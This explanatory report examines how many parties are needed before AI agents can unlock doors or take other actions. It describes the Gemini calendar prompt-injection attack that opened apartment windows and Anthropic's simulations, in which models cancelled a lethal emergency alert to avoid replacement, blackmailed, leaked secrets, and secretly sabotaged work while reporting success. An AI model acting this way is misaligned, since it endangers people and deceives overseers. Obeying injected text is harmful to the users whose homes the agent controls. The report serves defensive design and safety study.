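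Only a party with Administer, the highest access level, can change the list. By default, the app or hub that set up the device has this level, according to *studying Matter*, a discussion on the support forum of the chipmaker Nordic Semiconductor. In most homes this will be a phone app or smart speaker from a big company. If the company then adds an AI agent to the speaker, no new party needs approval on the lock, because the speaker already has Administer access. The company's software determines whether the agent can use all of that access.

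A lock can't easily detect whether a command from the family's hub started with a parent tapping a screen, a child talking to a speaker or an agent following a schedule, so the hub has to enforce any rule that treats them differently.

A household can also connect one lock to several companies' systems. Matter 1.6 added Joint Fabric, which lets those systems manage devices jointly. matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6* describes it as the release's most significant architectural change. Joint Fabric should save owners from setting up the same lock repeatedly, but it also makes knowing which systems have the Administer level more important, since an agent restricted in one company's app may have more freedom in another's.

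Matter has an extra safeguard for remote unlocking. An administrator can set a lock that supports the feature to refuse remote commands that don't include a valid PIN. The lock itself checks the PIN, so this limit applies even if someone deceives the agent. The safeguard is much weaker if the hub or the agent stores the PIN and adds it to every command, because commands from a deceived agent would then include a valid PIN too.

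### Asking an assistant to open the door

The question of who may ask for a door to be opened arose with voice assistants, well before AI agents. He et al. mention that a burglar could speak to an assistant through a cracked window. At the time of their survey, Google's speaker could recognise voices, but used this to personalise things like reminders, not for security.

Amazon, Google and Apple responded by adding a step before unlocking. As of 2025, Amazon's Alexa locked a door on request but unlocked it only if the owner had turned on that feature and the person speaking gave a PIN. Google let the makers of connected devices require either a PIN or a spoken confirmation. Apple's Siri generally required the owner's iPhone to be unlocked first, with a passcode or face scan. Amazon and Google have been moving customers to new assistants built on language models, so these details may have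 changed.

Alexa's rule is a simple version of what Fernandes and colleagues recommended, because it is stricter about unlocking a door, the riskier command, than about locking it. It adds little inconvenience, since locking requires no PIN and saying the four digits to unlock takes a couple of seconds.

Asking the user to confirm with a spoken "yes" catches misheard requests, but a burglar at the window could say "yes" too. A PIN would stop the burglar unless they had overheard someone say it. Requiring an unlocked phone is stronger than either because a stranger would need to have the phone in hand, but it is less convenient for someone carrying shopping.

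None of these is a two-person rule, because the person who asks for the door to open also supplies the PIN or the phone. The step helps to show that they are entitled to ask, but the decision is still theirs, and a dishonest babysitter who knows the PIN can use it. Letting one person decide is usually fine among family members. Given how strongly people in the survey felt about equality in marriage, few couples would want an assistant that made one of them ask the other for permission.

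Requiring a PIN to unlock a door may be more valuable with an AI agent than with older assistants, which mostly acted on what somebody in the room had just said. An agent also reads emails and calendar entries, and researchers have made Google's Gemini operate devices in a home by hiding instructions in text it read. If only people know the PIN, an attacker can't unlock the door by planting instructions this way. The protection disappears once the owner gives the agent the PIN so that it can open the door unattended, and landlords who buy an agent to let in plumbers will be tempted to do that.

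### Access for one repair

The permissions described so far can specify a party, a device and a kind of action. Some products also allow time limits. In a 2018 review of products on sale, He and colleagues found one smart lock that let its owner give a second person access for a limited period.

A landlord may want to allow an entry "only for this repair". The usual substitute is a code that works for an hour, but a plumber who finishes in ten minutes can come back during the next fifty, and one who steps out for a part in the second hour of a longer job can't get back in. To enforce the landlord's condition, the lock would need a signal that the repair was over. The condition "only if someone else ordered it" would require even more information, because it depends on who did what earlier, in a different system. Neither SmartThings' list of permissions nor Matter's four levels can express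 either condition.

Several published proposals offer a partial solution. He and colleagues suggest writing each rule as a combination of an action, a type of user and a context, such as the time, the user's location, who else is nearby or how the user has recently used the device. A landlord could use these rules to admit a repair worker only on weekday mornings when somebody is home. That is close to what many tenants would choose, but the proposal does not include work orders as a context.

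ContexIoT instead prompts the owner to decide while the app is running. That could work for a single repair, since the owner would know whether a plumber was due. But *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) argues that such prompts remove much of the benefit of automation. The old SmartThings apps also had a 20-second limit for each step, so an owner in the shower might answer too late. The same paper describes SmartAuth, which compares an app's code with its description to check that it does only what its users expect. This would be harder with an AI agent, whose behaviour depends on each new request and can't be read from its code in advance.

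*Tyche* (2018) proposes permissions based on risk. It assumes that some apps will be malicious or compromised and that owners will accept requests without realising the danger, so it tries to limit the harm an over-privileged app can do. This could help with the auto-lock app, but it doesn't address a repair worker or an agent that has a good reason to unlock the door today but not tomorrow.

The closest thing to a second party in a home is probably in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019), which presents an app that seven households tried for a month. The app had location-based controls, notifications of what others had done, and "supervisory access controls", which presumably let one person use a device only while another is around. If so, the supervisory control is a domestic version of the nuclear no-lone zone, and depends just as much on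 the second person paying attention.

The history table that Simon and Zurko described could express the condition "only if someone else ordered it" if somebody linked the lock to the system that records repair orders.

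## Two experiments on AI assistants that controlled devices or alarms

Smart-home permissions limit what an assistant can do to a lock or a window, regardless of its reason. An assistant with permission to open a window might do so because its owner asked, because an outsider tricked it or because it decided to on its own. In 2025, one group of researchers tricked Google's Gemini into opening the windows of a real apartment. Another group gave AI models control over a fictional company's emergency alerts and a motive to misuse that control.

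### Gemini and the calendar invitation

Assistants built on Gemini can read a user's email and calendar and control devices in the user's home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three of these assistants by planting instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user asked about upcoming appointments, the assistant read the planted instructions along with the real entries and followed them. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the instructions come from content the assistant reads and the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

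Gemini opened the windows and turned on the boiler and lights, although the user had not asked for any of this. An attacker would have needed the user's email address, a laptop and roughly the skills of a computing graduate. The researchers attacked only their own accounts. Readers could easily miss this in the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor that mentions "unauthorized access to users' emails".

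The paper covers 14 scenarios in five classes of threat.

| Class | What the planted text affects | Scenarios, with the researchers' risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | One conversation | Abusive language (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | What the assistant remembers between conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The part of the assistant that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
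| Automatic agent invocation | Another part of the assistant | Opening windows (critical), switching on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on the user's phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), taking details of meetings (very high), taking emails (critical), a worm that spreads by email (critical) |

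Nassi and colleagues carried out most of these attacks themselves. They relied on another researcher's demonstration for disinformation, and argued that a worm was possible because they had extracted emails.

The researchers rate 73 percent of the threats as high or critical, but the ratings listed in the paper come to 10 out of 14, or 71 percent. The higher figure seems to count video streaming twice, because the researchers achieved it through both a calendar invitation and an email.

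Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four kinds of damage: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The open window counts as critical because somebody could photograph the resident through it. The researchers gave a slightly lower rating, "severe", to the risk of a burglar climbing in, though many residents would probably consider that risk worse.

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as equipment, expertise and preparation time. Most of the attacks scored 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". These scores measure how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts one. According to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, such attacks are "exceedingly rare". The paper doesn't report how many attempts each attack took, so the 73 percent is best read as the researchers'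 judgement of what could go wrong.

### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. Before the paper came out, Google had added better filters for planted instructions, handled suspicious links more strictly, and made the assistants ask the user to confirm risky operations, including control of devices. Google says the defences worked when it reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests.

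Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the windows did open in the experiment. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google Workspace, was more candid about the problem elsewhere, saying "It's going to be with us for a while," according to Engadget.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that with a similar set of defences, no threat would rate above medium. That estimate is sensitive to small changes in the scores. With the defences in place, the six likelihood scores add up to 7, for an average of 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". They assumed that preparing an attack would take several months. If it took less than a month, the average would rise to 1.33 and the window attack would be rated "high". The original ratings are less sensitive, because taking a point off the likelihood of the window attack would only lower it from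 critical to very high.

### Why dividing the assistant did not help

Google had already split the assistant into separate parts for the calendar, email and the home. Each part's working material was private, and only a central model could start another part. This looks like a sensible separation of duties, since the part that read the invitation could not control the windows.

However, the central model received whatever the calendar part reported, including the planted text, and then sent a command to the home part. The calendar part couldn't open a window itself, but the text it passed on could lead the home part to open one. A landlord who uses one agent to handle complaints and another to control doors has the same weakness if the first passes a tenant's words on to the second.

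Nothing in the home system would have looked wrong, because the command came through the owner's account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, warns that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions someone has authorised. It advises security teams to check on whose behalf an agent is acting. In the apartment, the agent was in effect acting for whoever sent the invitation.

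Strangers can also use a complaints inbox to send text to an agent that can act, and in some ways it is an easier target than a calendar. Google Calendar users can choose to accept invitations only from senders they know, but a landlord has to read complaints from anyone. In the experiment, nothing happened until the user asked Gemini a question, while a complaints agent reads each message as it arrives. Nassi and colleagues expected this kind of automatic reading to make attacks possible without any action by the victim. A landlord's agent could also affect hundreds of homes instead of one.

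Confirmation is a strong defence at home because users know whether they wanted the window open. But an employee who sees a request to unlock an apartment for a plumber doesn't know whether a pipe is leaking there. They would have to phone the tenant or check a sensor before approving it.

The researchers also suggest comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outsider's text, and checking with the user whenever the two differ. This is a clever defence for a calendar, since reading out appointments should never open a window, but it would be almost useless for complaints, because every genuine complaint should change what the agent does.

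The researchers also recommend a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, and a button to reverse an action afterwards. They left the countdown out of their estimate because it puts the burden on the user. A reverse button would shut the window again, but it would not undo a burglary that took place while the window was open.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, starts from the premise that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Until somebody can, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

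- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

A new session starts without any of the earlier text in the agent's working memory. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must have supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The evidence for Meta's premise is good. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises an October 2025 study by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When attackers could adapt to each defence, more than 90 percent of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. A filter called PromptGuard missed 26 percent of fixed attacks but 94 percent of adaptive ones. Meta recommends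 a filter of that name, apparently the same one, as an addition to its rule.

Adaptive attacks are a realistic worry for landlords because a complaints agent, much like a system taking orders at a drive-through restaurant, does the same job all day and gives an attacker many chances to try something and see what happens. One participant in a Hacker News discussion of the two papers, copied on frontpage, contrasted the drive-through system with a personal assistant that somebody uses once for a task, which an attacker usually can't watch.

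Meta's rule allows a landlord several designs. The agent that opens doors could act only on readings from the building's own sensors, which removes the untrustworthy input. The agent that reads complaints could have no access to locks or tenants' records. Or one agent could do everything except the final step, which would need a person's approval. Meta's similar example is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details, but needs confirmation before it books anything.

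### What critics said about the rule

Simon Willison, a software developer whose earlier writing inspired the rule, liked it "a lot" but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that combining untrustworthy input with the power to change things can do harm even without access to anything private.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without that property can still change things, but not in "any systems that matter". Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

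The clarification makes the rule much simpler to apply to doors. A lock is a sensitive system and opening it changes something, so any agent that can open a door already has two of the three properties. Under the rule, it may also read messages from strangers only if somebody supervises it.

Read strictly, the rule also applies to agents that have nothing to do with doors. An apartment agent that reads tenants' messages, looks up their records and sends replies has all three properties. A commenter on frontpage asked whether most of the value of AI agents depends on having all three. If so, people would have to approve nearly everything and would end up approving it without checking. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that approval is disruptive or ineffective for some background tasks. It is researching whether other AI agents could supervise instead.

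Another participant thought the rule "just not enough, not even as a rule of thumb" and feared that managers would use it as an excuse to drop other protections. One of the rule's creators answered that Meta intended it as "a minimum bar", not as sufficient security. The original post supports this answer, warning that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. However, the diagram originally used the word "safe", which was likely to give some readers a different impression.

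In the discussion of whether a company can trust its own customer database, Willison said that anything an attacker might be able to write in is untrusted. By that test, a landlord's work orders are untrusted too, because they often contain the tenant's description of the problem. An agent that reads only work orders before letting in a plumber would still be reading text from outsiders, even though it would seem to have no contact with them.

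As a partial remedy, one participant suggested having the model return its answer in a fixed format, which ordinary software would check before anything happened. For a repair, the answer might contain only an apartment number and a type of fault. A person could still lie about a leak, as they could to a human clerk, but no hidden instruction would reach the agent that controls the door.

By August 2026, advice on agents that write software had become stricter than Meta's rule. Willison agreed with another researcher that an agent that might attract attackers is safe to run only in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable inside. Unlike a programming agent, an agent that opens real doors can't do useful work in a sandbox, so a landlord has to keep either text written by strangers or control of the doors away from it.

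### The emergency-alert simulation

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, examined a different danger, that an AI model might turn against the company using it, as some human insiders do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. Most of the tests concerned blackmail or leaking documents, but one gave the model control over a safety system. All of these models are now old, so the results don't describe current products.

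In the safety test, the model was instructed to serve American interests. It learned that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it with a model that had different goals. Kyle then became trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, which triggered an automatic call to the emergency services. The company had given the model the power to cancel such alerts for drills and false alarms. The model was told to cancel an alert only if it was certain that the alert was false, and was warned that cancelling could affect people's safety.

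Anthropic ran the scene 100 times per model and reported results for ten models.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cancelled the alert |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 0% |

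Anthropic also ran a control version in which the model had no conflict with Kyle. The ten models in the table cancelled the alert in at most 1 percent of those runs, so the conflict, not confusion about the controls, explains nearly all of the cancellations. Models also wrote out their reasons for cancelling. GPT-4.5, for example, described cancelling the dispatch as a "clear strategic necessity".

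Anthropic excluded models that cancelled more often than that in the control version, on the grounds that they had misunderstood the scenario. This was reasonable for a study of motives, but a building owner also has to worry about models that cancel genuine alerts out of confusion, because the person in the server room would die either way. The excluded models, apparently six of the 16, may therefore have been as unsuitable for the job as some of those in the table.

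### The objection that the scene was contrived

Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived" and said nobody should set up a model this way, and Willison called it "particularly contrived". The models had few options, and the important facts were close together in the text, which may have led the models to use every fact they had. Anthropic had also repeatedly adjusted the related blackmail scenario to make two of its own models misbehave.

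At least the blackmail test was done partly for publicity. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". LawAI, a legal research institute, took the alert results very seriously. Its commentary concludes that current models appear to have "virtually no hard red lines" when pursuing their goals or their own survival. That overstates the results somewhat, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never cancelled the alert.

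The objection is a strong reason not to treat 94 percent as the chance that a real agent would let someone die. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real case of such behaviour and didn't expect it to be common. The objection is a weaker reason to dismiss the experiment's evidence about permissions, because the models had a written rule against cancelling genuine alerts and most of them broke it when they had a motive.

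In a separate test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 explicit prohibitions, such as not to endanger people or use their private affairs as leverage. These instructions cut blackmail from 96 to 37 percent of runs, and leaks of confidential documents from 96 to 75 percent. The reductions are useful, but the remaining failure rates are too high for a security control.

When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was a test, the model blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it said it was being tested. This counts against the idea, at least in its simplest form, that the models behaved badly because they recognised a test and played along. But a model's statements about its beliefs aren't reliable, as Anthropic acknowledges.

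### Training models not to do it

Anthropic later found ways to reduce this kind of behaviour in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to gaps in safety training. Almost all the safety examples Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models were chats in which the model did not use tools. When the model read a dramatic email about its own replacement, it apparently treated the situation as the start of a story and behaved as AIs in stories often do.

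The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across the three tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well, even though those conversations did not resemble the tests.

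The advice conversations also improved the model's behaviour in a broader assessment, where training on look-alike cases did little. The researchers call look-alike training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training and scored zero on the three tests. A landlord should therefore give little weight to a supplier's claim that its agent passed a well-known safety test, unless the supplier can show that it didn't train the agent on anything similar.

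Kutasov and colleagues did not rerun the emergency-alert scenario, and they say that a result of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere. Their work covers only Anthropic's models.

A smaller finding was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a version of the sabotage test when the story called the AI "Claude" than when it had another name. Landlords often give their agents human names, such as Olivia in Raleigh. The finding comes from only one older model on one test, but a company that renames an agent could be weakening some of its safety training.

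In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers and found that some still acted without authority in simulations. In one scenario, an AI agent disagreed with an experiment that its team had approved. One of the 12 models secretly interfered with it in more than half of its 20 runs, another did so once, and the other ten never did. Open interference was much more common, with many models stopping or changing the work without permission but telling the team.

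In one of the secret cases, the agent also wrote the team's report and said the job had completed successfully. The project leader learned the truth only by asking specific questions before using the result. Clark and Wilson's separation between doing a job and recording it would have helped.

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to some models more than others. The model that interfered secretly was also the one that most often mentioned that it might be in a test. But a related incident has since happened outside a test, when an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent was running on OpenClaw, the software that one installer used to connect Brivo's doors.

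### Misled by outsiders or acting on its own reasoning

In the apartment experiment, the harmful goal came from an outsider, who used Gemini's access to pursue it. In the alert experiment, every email was a genuine message from inside the fictional company, so filters for planted text would have found nothing. The harm came from how the model reasoned about those emails.

Meta's rule would also have allowed the alert agent to run without supervision. The agent had sensitive access and could change things, but it read only internal messages, so it had no untrustworthy input. Training a model to reason better about ethics may not help either if the model believes its owner asked for the window to be opened.

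The two problems can also combine. In Anthropic's document-leaking test, models sent secrets to someone who merely claimed to represent a rival company that shared the models' goals. An outsider who knows an agent's goals may be able to manipulate it without hidden instructions.

In the Gemini case, one agent should read strangers' messages and a different one should operate doors or windows. This separation is enough only if the first agent doesn't pass the stranger's words to the second. Whoever approves an entry also needs evidence other than the message.

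The alert agent had two jobs that didn't need to be combined. It oversaw the company's email, where it learned about Kyle's plans, and it could cancel emergency calls. An agent that handled only alerts would never have learned that it could gain from Kyle's death. Anthropic makes a related recommendation that companies compare what a model can read with what the people it deals with need to know. It also advises them to require human approval for actions with irreversible consequences.

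In the control runs, which had no conflict, the models almost never cancelled a genuine alert. This suggests that even another copy of the same model could have been a useful check on the cancellation, if it judged the alert from the sensor readings without seeing the first copy's argument about American interests. A copy would still be a weak check against planted text.

An agent should also need a second party's approval to cancel an alert, because waiting is safe. The ambulance is already on its way while somebody checks, and the worst result is a wasted trip. The agent should still be free to call for help alone.

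## Measuring how many parties an agent needs for an action

A landlord who wants every entry to require two parties has to check whether the software enforces this. The number of agents involved is a poor guide. Google had divided its home assistant into separate parts, yet an outsider could get the windows opened with just a calendar invitation. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test, which is to take one result at a time, such as a payment or a deleted file, and count the fewest parties who could bring it about.

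### A bank with one clerk or two

In one example, a bank owes a client compensation. In the first version, a case handler deals with the client but has no access to payments, so nobody in the system can pay. In the second, the bank gives the handler direct access to payments, so the handler can pay alone. In the third, the handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one, so the client gets the money only if both act.

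The second version of the system can do something the first cannot, while the third differs from the second only in how many people that action takes. A bank that checked only whether its system could make payments would see no difference between the second and third versions, even though one of them lets a dishonest handler pay a friend.

Chen and colleagues call the payment an outcome and call the handler and the reviewer principals. A minimal sufficient coalition is a group of principals that can bring about an outcome but could not do so if any member were removed. In the third version, the handler and the reviewer form one. If a branch manager also looked on, the three could still make the payment, but they would not be a minimal sufficient coalition because the handler and the reviewer don't need the manager.

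| Version of the bank | Minimal sufficient coalition for the payment | Principals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has access to payments | None | The payment is impossible |
| The handler has direct access | {handler} | 1 |
| The handler requests, the reviewer approves | {handler, reviewer} | 2 |

An outcome can have several minimal coalitions. If the third bank also let its director make payments alone, {director} would be another minimal coalition, and the fewest principals needed would fall back to one. Similarly, an apartment building might require an AI agent to get a clerk's approval before unlocking a door, but a maintenance worker with a master key could still get in alone.

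### System authority and authority separation

To score a whole system, Chen and colleagues draw up a list of N outcomes that matter. Suppose the system can reach R of them, and let m(x) be the size of the smallest coalition that can bring about outcome x. The two scores are:

- System authority = R / N, the share of the listed outcomes that the system can reach.
- Authority separation = (the sum of m(x) over the R reachable outcomes) / R, the average number of principals needed.

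If the payment is the only outcome on the list, the bank where the handler pays alone scores 1 for both system authority and separation. The bank with a reviewer scores 1 for system authority and 2 for separation. The bank where nobody can pay scores 0 for system authority and has no separation score, since there is nothing to average.

The smallest coalition determines the score, even if that coalition can act only some of the time. If a landlord requires two approvals by day but lets the on-call worker unlock doors alone at night, m(x) for an unlocked door is 1. NIST's audited override would lower the score in the same way. The score is a reasonable measure of what could happen, but it doesn't measure how often one person acts alone.

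A standing permission doesn't add a principal either, because somebody counts only if the outcome needs a new decision or action from them. By this rule, a tenant who agreed in the lease to all future repair visits would not be a second party to any of them, but a tenant who must confirm each visit would be.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three AI agents that write software: OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents can do much more than programming, and the list of 599 outcomes includes reading a file of passwords, changing an account's permissions, permanently deleting an email, cancelling an order and moving a calendar event. Each entry specifies a result but not a method, so an agent meant to put a new version of a program into service must actually change the running program.

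The researchers studied the products' source code and carried out the operations in controlled environments. They supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, so their results show whether an action needs a reviewer's approval, but not whether a reviewer would have noticed anything wrong with it.

The table gives ten of the 13 configurations. The first four columns of figures are numbers of outcomes.

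| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Unreachable | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, ask for approval | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex, approve for me | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
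| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, "yolo" | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, "yolo" with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |

When Codex asks for approval, it can reach 597 of the 599 outcomes. It can bring about 318 of them alone and needs the user for the other 279. The average number of parties needed for a reachable outcome is (318 + 2 × 279) / 597 = 876 / 597, or about 1.467.

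With full access, Codex can reach all 599 outcomes without anyone else. This is only two more outcomes than before, and the main change is that 279 outcomes no longer need a person. Similarly, if a landlord switched off approvals for a door agent, the agent would probably open the same doors as before with nobody else involved.

Even in the cautious mode, Codex could reach 53 percent of the listed outcomes alone. Many of these are harmless, such as reading the current time, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But an owner who has chosen "ask for approval" may well believe that the agent asks about more than it does.

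In the "approve for me" mode, a second AI model called Guardian replaces the user as reviewer, and the scores stay the same. Guardian can also bring about 134 of the outcomes itself, 104 of them by reading information. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design, an agent system built at Amazon on the rule that no party able to author an effect may also authorise it. One model proposes a risky action, and a second model with no tools of its own judges it. In a building, whoever approves an entry would not be able to unlock the door.

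In OpenCode's planning mode, the agent can reach the same 537 outcomes as in building mode, all of them alone, because the mode restricts ordinary file editing but leaves other ways of making changes available. A buyer could not tell from the similar names that Gemini CLI's planning mode is much more restrictive. It removes the agent's general tool for running commands, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

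Gemini CLI's planning mode also shows why neither score is much use without the other. Its average of 1.092 looks lax next to the default mode's 1.857 only because the average leaves out the 523 outcomes that planning mode can't reach. The separation score doesn't count removing an unneeded permission as an improvement.

### When a second agent adds no check

A company can add a second agent through replication or separation. Under replication, either agent can bring about each outcome alone, while separation requires both agents to do their parts.

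| Arrangement | Minimal sufficient coalitions | Principals needed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, A | {A} | 1 |
| Replication: B can also act alone | {A}, {B} | 1 |
| Separation: R must approve what A does | {A, R} | 2 |

Both changes turn one agent into two, and a diagram of the system might look much the same either way. Chen and colleagues tell them apart by scoring each principal on every listed outcome. A principal gets 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if its smallest coalition has two members, 1/3 if that coalition has three, and 0 if it plays no necessary part. Its overall score is the average of these.

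When Codex asks for approval, the agent's score is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764, and the user's is (279/2) / 599, or 0.233. Codex can start helper agents to share its work. Each helper inherits Codex's permissions and also scores 0.764, while the original agent's score does not change. This is replication, and ten helpers would add ten principals that can act without one another.

In OpenCode, even Explore, a helper meant for looking around a codebase, can cause all 537 reachable outcomes alone. Gemini CLI's helpers vary more. One matches the main agent in most modes, another can only read, and a third can't cause any of the listed outcomes.

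Separating duties lowers the first agent's score. In Gemini CLI's "yolo" mode, the agent almost never has to ask the user and scores 0.916. When the owner turns on review by a second model, the first agent's score drops to 0.468 because it can do very little alone.

A landlord could apply this distinction when a supplier offers "a team of specialised agents". If the complaints, scheduling and vendor agents all have permission to unlock doors, each can open an apartment alone, and having three agents adds no check on entry.

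### Using the count in a building

None of the 599 outcomes involves a door lock or security camera, so the figures for Codex and the others don't measure how many parties a building's agent needs. The figures also apply only to the versions that Chen and colleagues examined. The method should transfer fairly well, since a landlord can list outcomes such as an unlocked apartment, a new door code, an exported recording and a deleted log entry, and ask who could bring about each one.

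The average is less useful than the answers for individual outcomes. Chen and colleagues weighted all 599 outcomes equally to simplify comparison, and say this doesn't mean they are equally harmful. Suppose a landlord lists nine routine outcomes and a tenth, an unlocked apartment. A system that requires a second party for the nine routine outcomes but lets the agent unlock apartments alone scores 1.9, while one that requires a second party only for unlocking scores 1.1. Most tenants would prefer the second system. Weighting the outcomes by importance would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

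The method also depends on finding every way to reach an outcome. Missing one can make the reported number of principals needed too high, but never too low. In a building, a master key in a desk drawer is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the software.

The largest gap in this measure is that it counts every reviewer as one principal, however careless or dependent on the agent. By this count, Gemini CLI's "yolo" mode with a model as reviewer scores higher (1.993) than the default mode (1.857), in which a person has to confirm 473 outcomes. The model might be the better reviewer, since Chen and colleagues note that people accept most of the permission requests they see, but the scores don't measure review quality. Two copies of one model would also count as two principals, even if they always made the same mistakes.

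### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

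Models from the same company shared more mistakes than other models did. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A landlord who pairs the best models from two suppliers may therefore get less independence than expected.

Kim and colleagues also had some of the models judge the rest. Each judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This matters for approvals because a company is quite likely to have a cheap model handle tenants' messages and a better one check the cheap model's requests.

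Models may behave differently on requests to enter an apartment than on exam questions, and some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, which would make several correct models look wrong together. But later studies with other tasks and newer models also find a lot of shared error.

Adding more checkers achieves little when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1) × c) independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent votes.

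When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were still wrong about one time in 11. The panel beat its best single member on only one of the three sets of questions, by 0.2 percentage points. People also shared mistakes on these questions, but less than the models did. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that on three similar tasks, a panel of 32 models was worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes.

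Models also fail together on questions with definite answers. This matters for detecting leaks, because a leak is either present or not, whereas these sentences were often ambiguous. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 problems wrong. That is 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. Seventeen is a small number of problems, but if the pattern holds, testing checkers two at a time would make a large panel look safer than it is.

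### Whether a different company's model helps

If adding models doesn't help much, choosing a more different one might. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, the second a share q, and the correlation between their errors is r, then the share that both accept is

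p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q)).

When the two error rates are equal, this formula is the same as the one for the two approvers of door requests, with r replacing the share of decisions that the second approver copies. If each model accepts one false claim in ten and r is 0.36, both accept about 4.2 percent of false claims. If r falls to 0.26, both accept about 3.3 percent.

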